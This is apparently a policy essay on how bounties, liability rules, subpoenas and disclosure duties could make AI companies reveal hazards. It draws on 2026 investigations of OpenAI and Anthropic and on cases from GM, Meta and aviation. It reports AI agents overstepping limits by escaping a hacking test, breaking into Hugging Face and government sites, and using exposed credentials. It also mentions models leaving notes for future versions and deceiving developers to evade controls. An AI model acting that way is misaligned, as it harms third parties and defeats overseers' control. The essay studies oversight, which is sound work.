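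Bounties could also lead people to create the crimes they report. *What About Turning Yourself In?* describes a "mole" who joins a banned project in order to expose it. At $100,000 per person, the mole would earn more by waiting for the team to grow or by recruiting new members. The risk that somebody else will report first limits how long the mole will wait, but the mole still has a reason to recruit. Hanson warns that a bounty larger than the fine would encourage hunters to induce crimes, while a fine much larger than the bounty could tempt a government that wants the revenue. He suggests countering that temptation by separating the officials who set fines from those who spend the money.

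### Fining an extinction risk

Hanson's formula gives absurd results when the possible harm is human extinction. Extinction Bounties' *How large should an extinction bounty be?* values a life at $10 million, in line with US government practice, and counts 8.2 billion people. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone then does expected harm of

$10 million × 8.2 billion × 0.000001 = $82 billion

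If the risk is one in a hundred, the figure is $820 trillion. Expert estimates of AI risk differ by more than a factor of 10,000, so no court could settle on a number, and no company or insurer could pay most of the possible amounts.

The site proposes $1 million per person instead, reasoning that talented people have other careers and won't risk bankruptcy for this one. A rich company might pay the fine and continue, so hunters could claim it again for each day the work went on. For 50 people, that is $50 million a day, or about $18 billion a year. This is nearly all of the $20 billion turnover of the company used earlier, and few companies would continue the work. But a $1 million fine no longer reflects the harm. An insurer would save at most $1 million by preventing one offence, even if the expected harm were $82 billion, so Hanson's case for letting insurers and clients choose their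 own precautions no longer applies.

Another difficulty is that some guilty individuals couldn't pay the bounty. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* suggests jail as a fallback and leaves open whether insurance should be compulsory. If it were voluntary, the most reckless researchers could go without it, and a hunter who caught one would collect only what that person owned.

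Bounty hunters could police AI research only if a law prohibited the hazardous work. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act regulate how developers manage risk, and neither bans training a more powerful model. *The Goal* would leave the definition of the offence "a little fuzzy", which is dangerous when strangers earn money from accusations. Violations of a limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to prove, but the limit would also penalise safe projects and miss dangerous uses of smaller models. *The Catches* replies that hunters earn nothing without a conviction, so they would lose money on baseless claims. This protects innocent researchers only if courts can tell safe work from dangerous work, which they often couldn't do on disputed questions about AI.

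Hanson's own proposal for AI, *Foom Liability*, needs neither a ban nor a price for extinction. Developers would owe damages for actual harm even if they had been careful, with a multiplier for signs that it could have been much worse:

D = (M + H)·k^N

H is now the harm to victims, M and k are numbers that lawmakers choose, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the incident, such as an AI deceiving people or fighting its owners for control. If M is $10 million, k is 2 and three warning signs contributed, an incident that did $5 million of damage would cost the developer ($10 million + $5 million) × 2³, or $120 million. Developers would have to carry insurance, and *foom liability*, a response on LessWrong, suggests cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious labs. This liability scheme seems more workable than a bounty on research, but it pays insiders nothing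 for reporting a danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

The *Next Steps* section of Extinction Bounties recommends piloting bounties in other fields before applying them to AI, choosing areas with existing legal boundaries and measurable harm. A pilot could show how often hunters accept money to stay silent and whether insurers monitor their clients or protect them. It would be much less informative about AI, where lawmakers would still have to define the offence and courts would have to recognise it before any harm occurred.

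## What can the law force out of AI companies, and what has it produced?

Governments can demand evidence that a bounty hunter could get only if somebody agreed to hand it over or sell it. In the second half of 2026, Alabama, California, the European Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the main US consumer-protection agency) all demanded information from OpenAI. The European Commission and the FTC also wrote to Anthropic. Congress spent two days questioning the head of Nvidia, which makes the most advanced AI chips. Most of the answers are still confidential, and the public has learned about safety failures at AI companies mainly from the companies, their victims and journalists.

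### The instruments and their reach

The table starts with the narrowest power and ends with the widest.

| Instrument | Who must answer | Cost of refusing | Usual grounds for resisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents (SB 53) | Developers of the most powerful models | Up to $1 million per violation | The event doesn't fit the definition |
| Information request (EU AI Act) | Developers of general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | The act doesn't cover the conduct |
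| Investigative subpoena (FTC or a state) | Companies, their staff and third parties | Usually nothing until a court orders an answer, then punishment for contempt | Outside the agency's authority, too broad, or privileged |
| Deposition in a lawsuit | The parties and other witnesses | Court sanctions, including losing the disputed point | Irrelevant, too burdensome, or privileged |
| Congressional subpoena | Almost anyone in the United States | Up to a year in prison and a $100,000 fine | No legislative purpose, or self-incrimination |

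A big advantage of a duty to report is that no official has to suspect anything first. SB 53, as enacted in 2025, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

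But the company decides whether an event must be reported. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it owed California no report, but the state could argue that agents escaping a test fit the last category. The reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, so even when a company complies, only officials see them.

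Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information it needs to check a developer's compliance. If the answers are inadequate, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, evaluate the model itself. The fines in the table apply to misleading or incomplete answers as well as to failing to answer. As Mondaq describes the rules, though, the power to interview people and inspect premises covers certain AI systems and not general-purpose models, so the AI Office can ask OpenAI what went wrong in a test but apparently can't summon the engineer who ran it.

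American investigators can question the engineer, but a company can slow them down by refusing to comply with a subpoena. The agency then normally has to ask a court to enforce it. The court checks that the inquiry is within the agency's authority and that the demand is relevant and reasonably definite. The company risks contempt only if it then disobeys the court, and until that point it loses little by delaying beyond lawyers' fees and goodwill.

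In a deposition, lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. They usually have the other side's documents by then and can follow up on an evasive answer immediately. In federal court, they normally get seven hours with each witness. But they need a lawsuit first, and judges often let companies keep transcripts sealed.

Congress has the widest reach because it needs only a legitimate legislative purpose, not a suspicion that someone broke the law, so it can ask about dangerous work that is legal. Its weakness is enforcement. The full House or Senate has to vote to refer a defiant witness for prosecution, and the Justice Department then decides whether to bring charges. Congress can sue instead, but that may take years. The Justice Department may be reluctant to prosecute an executive for whom the president has lobbied, as Donald Trump did for one at Nvidia.

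### Who can refuse to answer?

Unlike individuals, US companies have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court ruled this in *Hale v. Henkel* in 1906. In *Braswell v. United States* in 1988, it added that an employee who holds company records must produce them even if they incriminate that employee.

Suppose an engineer switched off the monitoring on a test and the model then broke into another company's computers. Investigators could get the engineer's work emails from the company. The engineer could still refuse to explain them, because unauthorised access to computers is a federal crime and the answers could be incriminating. If prosecutors were more interested in prosecuting the executives who ordered the test, they could obtain use immunity for the engineer, who would then have to answer or go to jail for contempt. Prosecutors could use the answers against the executives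 and the company. They could still charge the engineer, but they would have to prove that none of their evidence was derived from the answers.

When immunised testimony is widely known, prosecutors struggle to prove that their evidence against the witness is independent of it. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987 about secret arms sales to Iran. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. To immunise a witness, a congressional committee needs the votes of two-thirds of its members and a court order. Immunity also covers only criminal prosecution, so an engineer who testifies could still lose their job and shares.

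European law gives companies a little more protection. Under the 1989 *Orkem* ruling, the European Commission can demand facts and existing documents in competition cases but can't make a company admit that it broke the law. An AI developer would probably claim the same protection.

Attorney–client privilege is an American company's most useful protection against forced disclosure. It covers confidential conversations in which employees give the company's lawyers information so that they can advise the company, but it doesn't cover the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a company lawyer that monitoring was off, investigators can't demand a record of the conversation, but they can demand the system logs or ask the engineer directly. In practice, access to the facts helps only investigators who know what to look for. An internal report connecting the logs to the decisions behind them may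 be privileged if lawyers commissioned it for legal advice. Congress has long maintained that it can decide for itself whether to respect this privilege.

Trade secrecy mostly limits what the public learns. American courts and agencies rarely accept it as a complete excuse for withholding information, but they agree to keep secrets confidential, and the AI Act also requires officials to protect them. A regulator could therefore learn exactly how a model evaded its monitors but be unable to tell independent researchers.

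Classification is a harder barrier. A company that tests models for the military or intelligence agencies can't lawfully give classified results to an official without clearance, which excludes most of a state attorney general's staff. The federal government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. Congress can get around some of these limits in closed session. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that in November Senator Andy Kim called for a classified briefing on Nvidia as well as sworn public testimony.

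A confidentiality agreement generally can't block a valid subpoena, because two parties can't sign away a third party's legal power to demand evidence. Many agreements include an exception for disclosures the law requires. They may also require the employee to warn the company, which can then ask a court to narrow the demand. An insider who is willing to talk but afraid of a lawsuit may therefore welcome a subpoena, and lawyers sometimes arrange a "friendly" one. The same applies to evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Apollo's terms with OpenAI restrict what it can publish, but they would probably not excuse it from answering a court or a committee.

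### Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI

The most detailed public example of compulsion against an AI company began with a letter about the Hugging Face attack, which 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, sent to Sam Altman on 3 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, they told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop tests that push models towards advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. On 20 August Alabama followed the letter with a legal demand that repeated six of its requests almost word for word.

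The Office of the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests under a consumer-protection statute. Several concern the attack, including who was involved, what safety measures OpenAI had in place and how it learned of the attack. Others go much further, seeking all documents about any other incident in which an OpenAI model had entered a computer without authorisation, and any material on models that had left notes for future versions of themselves. Alabama also requested the names of staff who had raised concerns about testing, and everything on OpenAI's use of ExploitGym, the hacking test from which the agents escaped. The subpoena defines "OpenAI" as six companies plus their employees and board members.

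The instructions make it hard to answer selectively. OpenAI had to log each document it withheld as privileged, with the author, recipients, date and reason. If it no longer had a relevant document, it had to describe the contents, and if somebody had destroyed it, say who, when and why. The employee in charge of the response had to swear that the company had concealed and falsified nothing, and name people who could testify that the answers were complete. That employee would risk a perjury charge by knowingly signing a false account. But the employee vouches for completeness only to the best of their "knowledge and belief", and may not know what a research team left out.

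OpenAI had 25 days to respond, until 10 a.m. on 14 September. Two days after the deadline, Katherine Robertson, the attorney general's chief counsel, told CBS News that the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought". Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*, quotes her as saying that Alabama would establish what had happened and how OpenAI meant to fix it before deciding on further legal action. Robertson was then the Republican candidate for attorney general and had a reason to sound tough. Companies also often agree to hand over documents in stages, so missing the deadline doesn't prove that OpenAI was defying the state. There seems to be no later public account of whether OpenAI finished answering or whether Alabama went to court.

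If it did go to court, OpenAI would have a reasonable argument about scope. The Next Web points out that none of the 16 requests mentions Alabama's consumers or residents, and that the document states no penalty for refusing. More fundamentally, consumer law exists to stop companies from cheating customers. It applies awkwardly at best to a reckless internal test that damages another company in a different state, and hardly at all to a test that damages nobody. Alabama could use a suspected deception to open an investigation into safety, but it might find alarming documents without finding a violation it could charge.

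### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California is better placed because OpenAI has its headquarters there and SB 53 gives the attorney general, Rob Bonta, a safety law to enforce. At the end of September, he served an investigative subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks at OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's announcement described the subject but not the individual questions. Bonta said developers were responsible for preventing cyberattacks "either during model testing and development" or after release, so he evidently doesn't regard internal work as off limits.

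OpenAI replied that it looked forward to giving California information. Its spokesperson added that it had already notified affected organisations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. That is a sensible answer for a company in this position, but it also makes it hard to tell later whether the subpoena produced anything new.

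The FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, on 14 October. The agency confirmed this but would not discuss the contents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The details come from an unnamed source who spoke to the news site Axios. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* relays that the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing material, and information about privacy policies, and that the agency also plans to seek testimony from top executives and send demands to third parties.

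The demands to third parties could be the most informative. If they went to outside evaluators, the FTC could compare the evaluators' messages about a test with the company's and see what either side had omitted. The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is checking whether what the companies told customers matched what they knew. That would catch a company that misdescribed a failed test, as in Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, but not one that ran a dangerous experiment and said nothing about it.

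Also in mid-October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it violated consumer-protection laws. If the case survives early motions to dismiss, the states will be able to take depositions that a judge can enforce. That would give them more leverage than Alabama's subpoena has so far provided.

### Europe's first requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests at the end of the month. Some concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety requests, though Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

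In October the Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the models that had escaped from tests. Officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarised in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The Commission has not said whether the letters were simple requests or formal decisions. The difference could be important because, under the related rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply.

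It is also unclear whether the AI Act applies. It generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers think this covers the escapes. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who accepts that the rules don't apply during testing, but says they start to apply if the model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Even under this broad interpretation, the Commission couldn't investigate an equally dangerous test that stayed inside the company. Most hazardous AI development never escapes, so the Commission would be unable to ask about much of what insiders see.

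Both companies have replied to the requests, and on 4 December a Commission spokesperson said it was assessing their answers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The sources also said the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisation based in the EU, a fact it would need if its power depends on an effect on the market.

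### Facts that came out without compulsion

Nearly every important public fact about the 2026 incidents came from company disclosures and press reports rather than legal demands. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack and reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. OpenAI then acknowledged responsibility and said that its models had used exposed credentials on other public services. Alabama based its question about notes to future models on a Reuters report. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models when it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs after the Hugging Face attack became known. After a similar review, OpenAI announced in late September that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the SEC and the Census Bureau.

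Compulsion may still have contributed to that last disclosure. Alabama had demanded documents on every other unauthorised intrusion a month earlier, and a company that has to hand over bad news to one government has less to lose by publishing it. OpenAI might equally have published because the agencies concerned would find out anyway. Nobody outside the company can tell which reason mattered more. The same doubt applies to any estimate of what subpoenas achieve, because they can lead to more than the facts that officials extract and release, but not to everything a company publishes while under investigation.

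Private litigation has added sworn testimony, but little about dangerous models. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified in October 2025 in *Musk v. OpenAI*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's move away from its charitable origins. He described a 52-page memo accusing the chief executive, Sam Altman, of a consistent pattern of lying, which he had written for the independent directors before they briefly removed Altman in 2023. The accusation bears on whether a board can trust what its chief executive says about safety. The most specific safety allegation from that period was that Altman had wrongly claimed company lawyers had excused the model GPT-4 Turbo from a safety review. Sworn evidence can make such a claim more credible, but this one had already appeared in The Wall Street Journal, in an extract from a book by Keach Hagey.

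### Jensen Huang under oath

The fullest recent test of live questioning concerned chip exports. In late 2026, Congress wanted to know how Nvidia's most advanced AI chips had reached China despite US restrictions on selling them there. It was also asking about the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer. US officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, and the Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed for smuggling. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

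On 1 December, leaders of two House committees questioned Huang under oath behind closed doors for nearly 12 hours, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang's most frequent answers were "I do not recall" and "I don't know". This was the impression of a frustrated questioner, and the committees had not yet released the transcript. An Nvidia spokesperson called the appearance part of the company's commitment to transparency.

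A witness who claims not to remember runs little legal risk. To convict Huang of perjury over such an answer, prosecutors would have to prove that he did remember, and the best proof is usually a message he wrote at the time. Huang told the committees that he had regularly deleted his correspondence on messaging apps, including with President Trump, but promised to preserve it from then on. The recipients may still have their copies, but Congress would have to get them from the White House.

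The session did bring out some facts. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said Huang conceded that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which he had previously denied, though he did not specify Nvidia's. Huang also disclosed that the White House had given him guidance on his testimony, and the committees obtained the memo. Two days later, at a public Senate hearing, he went further and said he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were being smuggled (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). In November 2025 he had told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion". Federal investigators had been pursuing the smuggling for some time, so the main news was that Nvidia's chief executive now admitted it.

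Questioning a second witness probably produced more than another 12 hours with Huang would have. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified to the same committees on 2 December, and lawmakers said he contradicted Huang. In KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Meeks said Teter revealed that Alice Huang had asked Jensen Huang for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China. Meeks said Jensen Huang had not mentioned this the day before.

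Documents also helped senators question Huang. He had said in his prepared remarks that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China". But the Justice and Commerce Departments had already announced that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, so senators could ask when he had learned of the listing. According to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*, he couldn't recall, and said he had found out only that week why Teter listed the company.

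An inquiry into AI safety would face a worse version of this problem. Chips are physical goods, so a committee can check an executive's testimony against sales records, customs papers and the findings of government investigators. If the chief executive of an AI company said he didn't recall a warning about a model, the committee might be able to check his answer only against the company's own logs and the memory of whoever gave the warning. That person would be a better first witness, but the committee would need to know their name.

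### The Congress that convenes in January

Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, with majorities that Lau and colleagues put at at least 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas will follow. Meeks wants public hearings with Nvidia's directors and other executives, along with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The Senate Banking Committee, still under a Republican chairman, has already authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

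Most of the promises that Hendrix and Jackson quote from late November concern Nvidia and Trump's part in Huang's return to his job. Safety testing is less exciting than a story involving a suspected spy, a president and a company that lost about $1 trillion in market value within days of Huang's resignation. The Democrats' agenda also includes how AI companies disclose safety incidents, and a committee chair who takes up Casar's questions about the three dismissed OpenAI researchers could issue a subpoena. But nobody has settled which committee would lead. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, and some incoming chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction.

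A new law might reveal more than the hearings do. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Such a law would require companies to report some internal work before anything escaped and before an official knew what to ask. The bill would still need the president's signature, or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

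## Does compulsion lead companies to hide or avoid knowledge of hazards?

A subpoena can obtain only what someone at the company knows or has recorded, so a company that expects one can arrange to know or record less. Jensen Huang's habit of deleting messages left less on record, whatever its purpose. Companies can respond in four main ways, which differ in what they leave for investigators to find.

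| Response | Usually legal? | What investigators can still get |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying records | No, once the company expects an investigation | Copies that other people kept |
| Not writing things down | Yes | Witnesses' memories |
| Routing discussion through lawyers | Yes, if the company wants legal advice | The underlying facts, if they know what to ask for |
| Not running the test | Yes, unless a law requires the test | Nothing, because nobody knows the answer |

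Destroying records is the best-known way for companies to hide or avoid knowledge of hazards, but it may be the least important, because it is risky, often leaves copies behind, and is unnecessary if the company never tested for the hazard.

### Why a company might choose not to test

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models companies that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. In the model, a company that may keep quiet publishes good results and hides bad ones. If it has to publish both, the information is worth less to it, so fewer companies pay to find out.

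A simplified version shows how this could apply to an AI test. Let h be the chance that the test finds a hazard, B the benefit to the company of knowing about it, D the cost of disclosing it, and c the cost of the test. A company that can stay silent runs the test if

hB > c

A company that must disclose what it finds runs it if

h(B − D) > c

Suppose a thorough test of a new model's hacking ability costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a serious hazard. Finding the hazard would be worth $20 million to the company because it could fix the model before an expensive accident. Disclosing it would cost $15 million in delays, lost customers and legal fees. If the company can stay silent, the test has an expected benefit of $2 million, so the company runs it. If the company must disclose, the expected benefit falls to $500,000, which is less than the test costs, so the company doesn't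 run it. A disclosure rule would therefore leave everyone ignorant of a hazard that the company would otherwise have found and fixed.

With these numbers, the company would still test if disclosure cost less than $10 million. It would also test if the hazard were more likely, since a 30% chance of finding it would raise the expected benefit to $1.5 million. A duty to disclose therefore discourages tests for unlikely hazards first, and these may include the most catastrophic ones. If disclosing a hazard would cost the company more than it gains from knowing about it, the company won't test even when the test is free.

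This doesn't show that silence is better for the public. If most of the harm would fall on other people, a company might discover the hazard, decide that fixing it costs too much, and release the model anyway. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better. Their argument for letting companies stay silent depends on companies that test more also publishing more favourable results, which help customers choose products. That benefit does little for people whom an AI system could harm even though they never bought it.

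In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers are suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they can't tell whether it is hiding a bad result or never looked. Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors can't tell either. They think the state can do better because it can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. A duty to disclose therefore needs some compulsion, because otherwise a company could claim not to know.

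The two disclosure rules are equivalent if a company must pay for all the harm its product does, however careful it was, because customers then expect full compensation and don't need to know the risk. This result is less useful for a disaster that costs more than the company and its insurers could pay.

### What a duty to test changes

Lawmakers can also punish a company for not testing. In the example, a company that tests and discloses loses $500,000 on average, so it will test only if it expects to lose more by refusing. If inspectors catch a quarter of the companies that skip the test, the fine has to exceed $2 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would be enough only if inspectors caught more than half of them.

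| Rule | Average result of testing | Average result of not testing | Does the company test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to stay silent | +$1 million | 0 | Yes |
| Must disclose, at a cost of $15 million | −$500,000 | 0 | No |
| Must disclose, at a cost of $5 million | +$500,000 | 0 | Yes |
| Must disclose at a cost of $15 million, with an expected penalty of $1 million for not testing | −$500,000 | −$1 million | Yes |

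Polinsky and Shavell say requiring disclosure would be best if the government could perfectly control what companies find out, but regulators know too little to do that. For example, US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mattress manufacturers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

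An AI company would have a reason to exploit such gaps. Suppose a superficial test costs $100,000 and has a 1% chance of finding the hazard. The company would lose $50,000 on average by running it, a tenth of what it would lose on the thorough test. If the law required a test but not a good one, the company would choose the superficial one, and a clean result might reassure the public. The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so the quality of those evaluations is a practical problem for regulators.

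### General Motors and the words to avoid

General Motors (GM) is the best-documented example of a company discouraging candid records. In February 2014, it began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position, cutting the power and sometimes disabling the airbags. Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017) reports 124 deaths and 275 injuries linked to the switches.

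American carmakers must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of deciding that a defect affects safety. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM admitted missing this deadline and agreed to pay $35 million, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations. It also agreed to pay $7,000 a day for failing to answer NHTSA's questions fully and on time.

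In training slides from 2008, which NHTSA attached to the order, GM told engineers to "write smart" and avoid speculation and judgmental adjectives. The slides included part of a memo that lawyers had used against DaimlerChrysler at trial, and GM asked staff to imagine their own words in a newspaper. GM had also studied ten weeks of safety comments from people driving company cars and found "inappropriate language" in 34% of them, such as "Dangerous ... almost caused accident" and "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen". One comment that GM approved of described windscreen wipers that ran for a few seconds and then stopped for several minutes.

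The comment about the wipers is probably more useful to an engineer looking for a fault, but "almost caused accident" shows how urgently the company should look. Justice Counts, a legal blog, reports that the list of words to avoid included "defect", "safety", "bad", "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque". Engineers were supposed to write that something "does not perform to design" instead of calling it a defect, according to Electronic Design's *GM pays record fine, tried to limit engineers' vocabulary*. NHTSA (2014) complained that the training had also discouraged "dangerous" and "safety related".

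Deciding that a fault is a safety-related defect also starts the five-day clock. The slides' examples suggest GM worried mainly about lawsuits and headlines, but when staff avoid those words, it is also harder to prove when the company made that decision.

Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, found that a number of employees went further and took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. World Socialist Web Site (2014), a harsh critic of the company, quotes this finding. Investigators found no order against taking notes, so the belief alone was apparently enough to stop them.

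GM's lawyers also failed to pass on what they knew. The company's top lawyer learned of the lawsuits over its Cobalt model only in January 2014, though lower-level lawyers had approved a $5 million settlement for one victim. Keeping knowledge of a hazard within the legal department can therefore hide it from a company's leaders as well as from investigators. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, accepts that the profession can learn from Valukas's report but objects that parts of it reflect a misunderstanding of what such lawyers can do.

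None of this proves that fear of litigation caused the delay. Jennings (2016) puts more weight on a culture in which nobody wanted to bring bad news. Lawsuits may have made GM's records less candid, but one also exposed the crucial fact that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. Jennings describes how an investigator for the family of a woman killed in a Cobalt discovered this by taking two switches apart and comparing them, which GM had not done in more than seven years of its own inquiries.

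The consent order required GM to disavow the slides in its training and to enforce its policy against retaliation for safety reports. It also barred the company from postponing a recall meeting on the grounds that it hadn't yet found the precise cause of a defect, so GM had less to gain from not knowing the cause.

### Meta's research after the leaks

The evidence about Meta is thinner and disputed. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal research on how the company's products affected teenagers and others. In September 2025, The Washington Post reported on documents that current and former staff had given to Congress. The staff alleged that Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects soon after the leak. Under the alleged new rules, researchers could involve lawyers, which might make their discussions privileged, or describe findings more vaguely and avoid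 words such as "illegal".

Meta called the allegations a false narrative built from a few examples and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since early 2022. That number shows that the research continued, but not which studies nobody proposed or what lawyers removed from the ones that went ahead.

If the allegations are true, Meta was reacting to a whistleblower rather than a subpoena. Large whistleblower rewards might therefore make companies cautious about what they study, as well as about who sees the results. However, the evidence for both GM and Meta is anecdotal. To measure how much testing disclosure rules prevent, researchers would need to compare similar companies that face different rules.

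### Protecting people who report errors

Aviation regulators have tried to get more information by making it safer to admit mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after the crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports.

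NASA removes names before sharing reports, and FAA rules prevent the FAA from using them to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a mistake another way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can still avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can record a violation. To qualify, the mistake must have been unintentional, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.

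Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent NASA well over a million reports. This strongly suggests that protection encourages reporting, but there is no comparable group of pilots without protection to show how much. Many reports are probably strategic, since a pilot who thinks a controller noticed a mistake has a good reason to file one quickly. Strategic reports can still be true and useful. NASA warns that the reports it receives can't be used to measure how common a problem is.

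AI researchers mostly fear losing their jobs and shares, which a promise from a regulator wouldn't prevent. Pilots, by contrast, fear losing their licences, which the FAA controls.

Environmental regulators offer companies a similar bargain. Under its audit policy, the US Environmental Protection Agency can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it within 21 days, corrects it promptly and meets several other conditions. The agency can still recover what the company gained by breaking the rule. In a 2004 study, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared these self-reported violations with ones the agency had found itself. The self-reported violations were mostly smaller matters, such as missing paperwork. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to report themselves after recent inspections or enforcement.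 Leniency seems to work best when companies expect to be caught anyway, and it may reveal few of the most serious violations.

Experience in medicine shows that legal protection alone doesn't ensure that people report harm. Congress made many reports of medical errors confidential in 2005, but in 2012 the US health department's inspector general estimated that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff often hadn't realised they should report an event. An AI engineer could easily have the same trouble deciding whether odd behaviour counts as a "critical safety incident".

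Error counts can also mislead regulators. In 1996 Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital units and found that the better-led ones recorded more medication errors. She suggested that staff there were more willing to admit them. A regulator that treated the AI company with the most reported incidents as the most dangerous might punish the company whose staff were most honest.

### Alabama's request for names

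One of Alabama's demands to OpenAI could discourage the kind of warnings it is meant to uncover. In Request 8, the state asks the company to identify "every employee, officer, and agent of OpenAI who has raised any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of any model testing. The Office of the Alabama Attorney General defines "identify" as giving enough information to find a person's name, home or business address, telephone number and email. Request 9 is for every document about those concerns. As The Next Web points out, Request 8 has no date limit and isn't confined to the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also doesn't distinguish a formal complaint from a worried message to a colleague.

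The request is useful because investigators need names before they can question anyone. The list would presumably include the two employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring, and the documents could show who had ignored them. Alabama could then approach these people directly.

To comply, OpenAI would have to search its own files and list everyone who had objected. People who complained in confidence would have no say in being listed. A colleague who heard about the list might raise the next concern aloud instead of in writing, or not at all, and managers might start telling staff to "write smart", meaning to keep damaging statements out of writing. However, a company that fires someone it has just named to a state investigator invites suspicion of retaliation, so being on the list could protect people. No public evidence shows which effect is stronger.

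Earlier in August, 15 state attorneys general had sent OpenAI a letter asking it to make sure that no staff "face any adverse action for engaging in any protected whistleblowing activity". The Next Web says the letter and the subpoena work together, but the letter is not an order and covers only "protected" whistleblowing, while Request 8 of the subpoena covers any concern. An engineer who warned a manager about a reckless but legal test could be on the list without any protection. The subpoena contains no promise about retaliation or how the state will use the names.

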